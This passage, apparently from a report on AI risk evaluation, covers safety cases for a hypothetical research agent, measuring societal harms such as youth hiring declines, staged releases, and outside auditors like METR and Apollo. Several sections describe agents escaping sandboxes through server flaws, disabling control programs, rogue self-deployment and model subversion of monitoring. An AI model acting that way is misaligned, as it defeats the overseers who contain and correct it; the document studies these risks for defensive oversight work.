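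Capability tests can still trigger precautions without proving that anything is safe. A single success shows that a model has an ability, and a near miss may be reason enough to act. OpenAI tightened its security in August on the grounds that it could not rule out the Critical level, weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached it.

If a company takes precautions only after a model passes a test as hard as the real danger, the model will already be dangerous when it first passes. The company should set the trigger at an easier task, though it will then sometimes take precautions against a harmless model. Hong and colleagues argue that biology benchmarks may overestimate how much models help in a laboratory, so a trigger based on those scores could impose filters on scientists for little benefit. That burden is acceptable if the company can remove the filters later. It would need better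 evidence before permanently cancelling a useful medical system.

### A safety case for the research agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To write one, a company must connect its test results to its safety claim, so reviewers can see which results the claim depends on. A risk case is an argument for the opposite conclusion. It describes the most plausible way the system could cause a catastrophe, and the company has to respond.

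METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments partly serve as a risk case. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 clearly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's February argument about automated AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

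The company with the research agent wants to claim that version 30 will not cause a catastrophe through computer systems outside the company. A short safety case, with the objections from a risk case beside it, could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach outside systems | It has no route to the internet, and testers have tried to find one from inside | OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw in an internal server |
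| Software would stop an attempt to get out | A control program freezes the agent at the first forbidden connection | An agent that takes over the control program could switch this off |
| Employees can't use the agent for an attack | It only drafts messages, and the company logs every request | An employee could copy the agent's work and use it elsewhere |
| The programs it hands over are safe to use | A person reviews each one before anyone installs it | The reviewer may not understand a new kind of program |

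The claim about the programs is the weakest step. The company can inspect its network and its control program, but reviewing a new program depends on whether a person can understand it. The sandbox doesn't help either, because the program has left it.

Suppose the agent hands over 1,000 programs a year and one of them has a dangerous flaw. If reviewers catch 90% of such flaws, one gets through every ten years on average, compared with every two years if they catch only half. The company can't assume that last year's catch rate still holds, because the programs may become harder to understand.

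The company had decided in advance to accept no more than one chance in 100,000 a year of a catastrophe. Suppose one missed flaw in 1,000 would cause one. Even with the better reviewers, the risk is

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

a year, or ten times the limit. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, so the company would be unwise to approve the agent just because a lower guess brought the answer under the limit.

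The company could instead limit the damage from a missed flaw by giving each program few permissions, installing it on a few machines first, and keeping it off any system that many outsiders depend on. A missed flaw might then cost the company money but would have no obvious path to a catastrophe. The company would need a new safety case before it sold one of the agent's programs to a hospital or a power company.

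## Evaluating effects on society

A safety case for one program can't cover harms that no single program causes. Suppose the company starts offering the research agent to outside research groups, and it helps each researcher write one extra paper a month. With 1,000 researchers, that makes 12,000 extra papers a year. Even if every paper were sound, having three reviewers spend four hours each on every one would take 144,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 80 people.

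Tests of the agent would miss harms that come from many people using it at once and harms that take months or years to appear, such as a firm that stops hiring juniors and later runs short of experienced staff. Changes that follow a release may also have other causes. In Canada, youth hiring fell between 2022 and 2026 even in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Someone who compared only the years before and after ChatGPT might have blamed AI for the whole decline. Evaluators therefore need a comparison group of people or firms that resemble the users but don't have the AI system.

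### Turning four worries into numbers

Sheth and colleagues worry that open-ended AI will make discoveries faster than institutions can absorb them. A company can track this problem as a backlog of unreviewed reports. If a review office can handle 40 reports a month and receives 50, the backlog grows by ten a month. After a year, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one waits three months for review.

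They also expect some output to be plausible but worthless. To measure this, independent experts could judge a random sample of reports without knowing which ones involved AI, then check six months later whether anyone had reproduced the results. The judge shouldn't be the model that the system uses to decide what is interesting, because the system will already have selected results that this model rates highly.

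Changes in people's values are harder to measure. Evaluators can put the same questions to the same people before and after they start using the system, and to similar people who don't use it. A change is not always harmful, since people also change their minds for good reasons, so evaluators could show people the evidence against a claim they picked up from the system and see whether they still believe it. User ratings won't help much, because Sheth and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people's preferences adapt to what the machine produces. If that happens, satisfaction would rise as the problem got worse.

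To measure unclear responsibility, the company could pick 50 real decisions in which the agent played a part and separately ask the customer, the deployer and the model's developer who would be responsible for each one if it went wrong. The measure is the share of decisions for which they name nobody or name each other.

Simple counts of scientific papers can mislead. In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a cap on submissions. The cap suggests that arXiv is struggling with the volume, but it doesn't show how many papers are worthless or how many AI helped to write. The number of submissions is also no longer a reliable measure, because it now depends partly on the cap.

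Evaluators could instead have experts judge two samples of papers with the dates removed, one from before AI writing tools spread and one from today. Suppose the share worth reading fell from 60% to 45% while the number of papers doubled. For every 100 earlier papers, there would now be 200. The number worth reading would have risen from 60 to 90, and the number not worth reading from 40 to 110. The field would have more useful work, but readers would have a much harder time finding it.

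### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of usage data | What people ask an AI system to do | What happens to them later, or to people who don't use it |
| Survey | How people feel and what they say they do | Whether AI caused the feeling |
| Randomised trial | The effect of access on the people in the trial | Effects that take years or spread through a whole country |
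| Staged release with a comparison group | The effect of real use over several months | Effects that also reach the comparison group |
| Tracking of labour or publishing data | Whether a whole country or field is changing | How much of the change AI caused |

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence of causation because it assigns access to the AI system at random. But it can still be too small, like the laboratory trial in which only nine of 153 novices completed the central tasks.

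### Anthropic's shared usage data

AI companies hold most of the records of how people use AI. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups study some of its records: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot as probably the first time outsiders have run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

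Each group had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Software then clustered similar answers, dropped clusters that were too small, and gave the researchers a description and a count for each remaining cluster.

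The Stanford researchers found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

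The researchers had real independence, since they could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and the company could object only on grounds of user privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew and had the final say over which data to share. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff removed or edited descriptions covering 3–4% of the conversations in each study, mostly to hide how people had got round its safeguards.

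A bigger problem is that Claude made the judgments and nobody could check them against the conversations. When Anthropic tested how well the tool grouped conversations by topic, about 3% did not clearly fit their group. Anthropic has not validated the tool on questions about a user's feelings or Claude's behaviour, which matter more for social harm. If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will name a problem even when there wasn't one. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading results, and it advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is.

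The pilot also covered only individual accounts, leaving out the business customers whose data would be most useful for studying jobs. Each study drew a fresh sample, so researchers could not track whether a person became dependent on Claude or lost a skill over time. The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, but cheerful users may also prompt warmer replies.

Privacy is a good reason for some of these limits. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. That will protect people better but also hide harms that affect only a few users.

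### Companionship and loneliness

A 2026 Gallup study of people aged 15 to 22 found that those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI companion, so this doesn't show that AI companions make people lonely.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely and an AI companion has no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people use a companion, and so do a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) are lonely, compared with 100 (14%) of the 700 non-users. A survey would find that users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the companion had no effect. Users could still be lonelier than non-users if the companion helped a little. A third factor, such as a recent move to a new town, could also lead to both loneliness and companion use.

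Asking the same people again six months later would help show whether loneliness or heavy use came first. A randomized trial would be better, though it would be wrong to push lonely teenagers into heavy use. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use an AI companion and want to cut down, give a random half of them a tool that limits their time with it, and compare loneliness in the two halves after three months.

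Even a trial that randomises individual pupils could miss a social effect. If half the pupils in a school spend their evenings with an AI companion, the other half have fewer friends to talk to. Both groups might become lonelier by the same amount, so comparing them would show no difference. Researchers could avoid this by randomising whole schools, though they would need many more participants.

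### Young workers in three countries

Economists have studied AI's effect on jobs more thoroughly than the other harms, but they still disagree about how much AI has contributed to the decline in hiring of young people.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

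$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81,$$

so employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace. There was no general collapse. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

Older workers showed no similar gap, so a shock that hit everyone in an exposed occupation equally can't explain the result. The gap also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and accounted for remote work and interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their findings as descriptive, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

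The French evidence covers new hires, not total employment. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that, for people aged 21 to 29, this hiring fell by 28.3% in the most exposed jobs and 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. For people over 50, the gap was 3.8 points.

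Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that fewer young people also left, with endings of permanent contracts down 23% in the most exposed jobs. An employer that used to hire 20 young people a year and lose 20 would now hire about 14 and lose about 15. Its headcount would hardly change, but it would hire six fewer young people a year. This may be why the study found no clear fall in total employment at the firms that used AI intensively.

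Using national labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so the decline may have happened because firms hired too many people during the pandemic.

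The Bank of Canada also used the Labour Force Survey, but its findings were less reassuring. Unemployed people were having more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about the same. The two institutions measured different things, and the hiring rate among people in work can stay steady while unemployed people struggle to find jobs.

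The state of the economy matters too. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, reported in Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*, attributed 2.9 percentage points of the rise in US youth unemployment between April 2023 and late 2025 to a shortage of job openings, and 1.1 points to employers shifting towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills.

AI probably explains part of the gap in the United States and France, since the gap is widest among young people in the jobs AI can do most easily, but nobody can yet say how much. The French researchers had data on how intensively firms used AI only for early 2026, long after hiring had begun to diverge. It may also be getting too late to find a good comparison group. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by then, and the firms that still don't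 use it may be unusual in other ways.

### A staged release for the research agent

A company can avoid this difficulty by setting up the comparison before it releases the system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes staged release as making a system available gradually. If the company also chooses at random who gets access first, the release becomes an experiment.

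Suppose 60 research groups have asked for the agent. The company collects three months of baseline data from all of them, then gives them the agent in random order: 20 groups in month 4, 20 in month 10 and 20 in month 16. For the first six months of use, the 40 waiting groups are the comparison. Because all 60 wanted the agent and the order was random, the first 20 shouldn't be systematically more eager or better funded than the rest.

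| Indicator | Baseline | Comparison | Pause the next stage if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in which independent experts find a serious error | 10% | Waiting groups | The rate is 5 points higher |
| Decisions for which nobody can name the person responsible | 5% | Waiting groups | The rate is 10 points higher |
| Projects that began with a researcher's own idea | 70% | Waiting groups | The rate is 20 points lower |
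| Time a report waits for outside review | 4 weeks | Earlier years, and fields that don't use the agent | It exceeds 8 weeks |
| Researchers under 26 hired | 2 per group a year | Waiting groups, then national data | No trigger, because there are too few hires |

The waiting groups would be a poor comparison for review times. If all 60 groups send their reports to the same reviewers, the agent's extra reports delay everyone equally, so review times will not differ between the two sets of groups.

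To measure the error rate, experts read ten reports from each group, 200 from groups with the agent and 400 from groups without it, and aren't told which are which. If the agent doubled the error rate to 20%, the pause would take effect about 90% of the time. If it raised the rate only to 13%, the pause would take effect a little over a quarter of the time. If the agent had no effect, chance alone would still cause a pause about once in 20 releases. These figures assume that reports from the same group are slightly alike. An unnecessary pause would delay the next 20 groups by a few months, which is tolerable.

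The company also needs a condition for withdrawing the agent. It could withdraw the agent from the first 20 groups if a second sample, three months later, again shows an error rate at least five points higher. Withdrawal is realistic only if the groups can still work without the agent, so each group should do one project in ten without it. Withdrawal won't undo some effects, such as a graduate missing out on a job in month 5.

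An open-ended system complicates the experiment because it changes during it. After six months of weekly revisions, the groups will have used about 26 versions, so the result applies to the revision process as a whole and not to any one version. The company could give ten of the first 20 groups a version that never changes. If errors rose only in the other ten, the revisions would be the likely cause, though with so few groups only a large difference would be convincing.

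### Harm that no single company causes

The first 20 groups would normally hire about 20 young researchers in six months. If the agent cut that by a fifth, they would hire 16, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A deployer could reasonably object that it can't measure the agent's effect on employment and causes only a small part of that effect.

Suppose 20 companies each sell an agent that adds 5% to the number of reports a review office receives. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they double the office's work. One company's usage data also won't represent usage across the industry. In September 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude's usage but less than 8% of ChatGPT's, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025).

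Researchers can pool data from several systems. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes an AI Observatory that combines 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models. The Observatory covers far more systems than any company's report, but has about a tenth as many conversations as each study in Anthropic's pilot.

The companies that deploy AI systems still hold information that nobody else has, such as when each customer started using a system, how much they use it and for what. The French researchers lacked this history. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had some of it, because Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. They used it to find that young people's employment had fallen mainly in occupations where Claude mostly replaced human work, and was flat or rising where Claude mostly assisted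 people.

A deployer can measure errors and responsibility among its own customers, but no one can reasonably ask it to prove its effect on a national labour market. It can also publish when customers in each industry started using its system and what they use it for, using the same categories as other companies and leaving out small groups. Statisticians could then compare those figures with payroll records. Researchers who collect data without a company's consent may also need legal protection, which only governments can provide.

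### Giving affected people a say

Sheth and colleagues want the public to be informed and consulted about deploying open-ended AI, because of its cost and its risks. Customers are the easiest people to consult, but the people harmed are not always customers. For example, a graduate who never gets an interview because of AI isn't a customer and doesn't appear in the usage data.

For the research agent, the company could form a paid panel of 24 people: six junior researchers, six recent graduates looking for research jobs, six reviewers and six people who rely on the research, such as patients. It could choose them at random from volunteers, to avoid picking only people who already like the product. The panel should meet before the baseline period, while it can still change what the company measures. For example, reviewers might care less about the average wait than about the occasional report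 that takes a whole day to disprove.

A panel that can only give advice is easy to ignore. The company could let 16 of the 24 members delay the next stage for up to 60 days, and promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a recommendation. Members might block a useful product out of a general fear of AI. The time limit reduces that risk, and an independent statistician could help the panel interpret the results.

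The panel can also consider responses short of withdrawal. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a harmful use, defending against the resulting harm, and remedying the damage. If the agent led to more reports than the reviewers could handle, the company could limit how many each group submits, or pay for more reviewers. If young researchers lost their jobs because of the agent, the company could compensate them. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a large enough payment could leave people who lose their jobs financially better off than before, though the junior researchers on the panel might prefer a training post.

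## Agreeing terms with outside evaluators

The panel can delay a release, but its members can't tell whether the research agent's sandbox is secure or whether the company counted its test results fairly. A customer who reads the company's safety case can't tell either. The company therefore needs a third-party evaluator, and the two have to agree on what the evaluator will do, see and publish.

### Four jobs for an outsider

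An evaluator can repeat the company's own tests, for example by rerunning a sample of the research agent's 30,000 leak tasks. This catches mistakes and selective reporting, but it misses any problem the original tests don't cover. If none of the tasks involves a shared folder, rerunning them won't reveal a leak through one.

An evaluator who runs new tests, with different tasks and attackers, may find weaknesses the company never thought of. Running new tests takes longer and usually requires more access.

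A third job is to review the company's reasoning. When METR (2025) first did this for Anthropic, it read internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) later agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Such a review is useful even when the evaluator accepts the conclusion, because the company learns which parts of its argument need better evidence.

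Finally, an evaluator can examine the organisation: who approves a release, whether employees follow the rules, and what they do when an alarm goes off. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue despite a security alert, a problem that no test of the model would have revealed.

In November 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside work it used: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe a model. It did not list outside examination of OpenAI as an organisation.

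### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of an AI developer's safety and security claims, based on information that the public can't see.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors could miss | Rough cost |
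|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some safeguards switched off; a few documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
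| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

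The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1, they take its statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them. An AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if the company is determined to cheat, and might be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

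Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They give their cost estimates with "very high uncertainty". Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits. The paper's lists of what each level can detect are judgments. A company could test them by planting a fault for the auditors to find.

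Their best argument for examining whole companies is that auditors can be right about what they examined and still misjudge the risk. For example, auditors might approve a public chatbot while employees use a more powerful internal version with fewer limits. They might confirm that the company's product is secure without checking the servers from which a thief could copy the model. When auditing the research agent, they might find that its underlying model refuses harmful requests but overlook the tools the agent has written.

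The agent's weekly revisions are another problem, since a three-month audit would span about 13 of them. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to come with its assumptions and to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. A finding that the agent has no route to the internet could remain valid until someone changes the network, but a finding that its tools are safe would lapse at the next revision. The evaluator would therefore need to check the revision process as well as the current version.

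The four levels were designed for companies that train their own models. A deployer that rents a model can't show anyone the model's weights or training data. The deployer has to rely on an outside report about the model's developer, and hire its own evaluator to assess the harness, the network and the people who run the agent.

### What the contract should settle

A good result is evidence only about what the contract covers. If the contract covers only version 30 inside its sandbox, a clean report provides no evidence about the programs the agent hands over, which were the weakest step in the company's safety case. The evaluator should choose the methods and be free to widen the scope after finding something unexpected.

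Access should include a test environment that the company can't watch, so that the company can't prepare the agent for the evaluator's tasks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors make an "adverse inference" when a company refuses a request without a good reason, as financial auditors do. For example, if the company won't release the monitor's logs for a particular week, the evaluator shouldn't assume that the monitor was working. They also recommend having a fair way to settle disagreements.

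Staff interviews are useful only if the evaluator can reach people who know about a problem. Suppose three of the company's 100 employees know that reviewers have been approving the agent's programs without reading them. An evaluator who interviews ten employees at random has about a 27% chance of meeting at least one of them. With 40 interviews, the chance is 79%. If managers choose the ten, the chance could be zero. Employees should therefore be able to contact the evaluator privately. METR proposed in October 2026 that AI developers allow private interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

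An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of all financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. The company with the research agent could at least pay the full fee in advance, so that it can't withhold payment after a bad result.

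An outside evaluator may hold several companies' secrets, so its own security matters. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on its premises, using monitored company computers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest "clean teams", borrowed from company mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest.

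Before the work starts, the company and the evaluator should agree on what the company may remove from the published report and how long it may delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use. But if the company took 90 days, the research agent would have revised itself about 13 times, and the report would describe a version no longer in use. The evaluator could publish its overall conclusion at once and hold back the details of an attack until the company has fixed the flaw.

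The contract also has to cover withdrawal. If either side stops the work, the evaluator should be free to announce that it has stopped, who ended it and how far it had got.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

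METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without people's knowledge or permission. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. The research agent, for example, might be able to copy itself to another server and might try this to finish a task, but it has no opportunity while it can't reach another server. A new network connection would give it the opportunity even if the model stayed the same.

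METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected that limitation to change substantially within months.

No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR describes as an improvement on some of its earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR disclosing its departure. Suppose six companies join such an exercise, three of them have a serious weakness, and two of those three leave. The published report would cover four companies and show the weakness in only a quarter of them, although half of the original six had it.

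The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, but it stands by its conclusions. These choices matter most to readers who want to know which of the four companies is safest. They affect the general finding less, which was not flattering to any of them.

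### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to its internal systems and staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

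Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models are off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears its designs could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share design details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team separate from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team has learned.

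METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Even a narrow category of redacted material can include the most important evidence, as it did when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment. But METR told readers how much was missing, so they knew to treat its estimate with more caution.

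Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Reuters reports that evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. An "independent evaluation of Anthropic" may therefore come from an evaluator with fewer rights than METR.

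METR's access at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1, because METR can speak to employees and look beyond a single model. AAL-3 would require authority to examine everything, including the designs METR is not currently allowed to see.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the four firms can use model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

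Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment and control or that of its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to support:

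1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming find no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim covers everything that happened inside the company, but Apollo can examine only agreed models and periods. If a model had attempted subversion once and Apollo saw a random tenth of the records, Apollo would have a 10% chance of seeing the record of that attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

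The strictest terms concern conversations with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. According to Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns in a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

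Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can check the claim and publish it if it has the monitor's logs, but it needs OpenAI's confirmation if the logs are outside its scope. Requiring confirmation keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the report. It also makes it hard for an employee to raise a problem without the company finding out, and an outsider is least likely to discover these problems alone.

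METR will at first examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run it can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee, and it approves the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.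 Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most capable ones. It writes that its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of its findings. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair. The work could make the models safer without giving the public much independent assessment. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

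| | METR's four-company report | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Rogue deployments by internal agents | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Subversion by models | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Company's control over publication | Each company approved the use of its non-public information | Redactions in predefined categories | Redaction of confidential evidence; limits on the use of staff conversations | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
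| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Redactions it considers highly relevant, but not a company's exit | Whether it thinks redactions were justified | Effects of redactions and refusals to confirm | Access that it requested and OpenAI refused |

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the narrowed scope could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models might act against users. An inconclusive report would still be useful if Apollo explained which missing evidence had prevented an answer.

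### Who is independent?

Anthropic wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of red teaming and alignment tests, which involves Accenture's AI business, Faculty. According to Clubic, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The payment doesn't make Accenture's findings wrong, since companies pay their financial auditors too, but a partner with so much invested in the same field has more to lose from a damaging report than an evaluator hired once. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

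METR takes no funding from the large AI companies, although it accepts free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still doubt its independence because, they argue, METR and Anthropic both have roots in the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs could make an evaluator overlook the same things as the company, but they could also make it stricter about catastrophic risk. Adding a second evaluator with a different background would be a better remedy than excluding METR.

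Apollo Research announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Readers of its reports should check who its investors and customers are.

Even an unpaid evaluator needs a company's permission to return. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research said they wrote their report on the Hugging Face incident partly with the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents in mind. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by the findings.

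In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But sources told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

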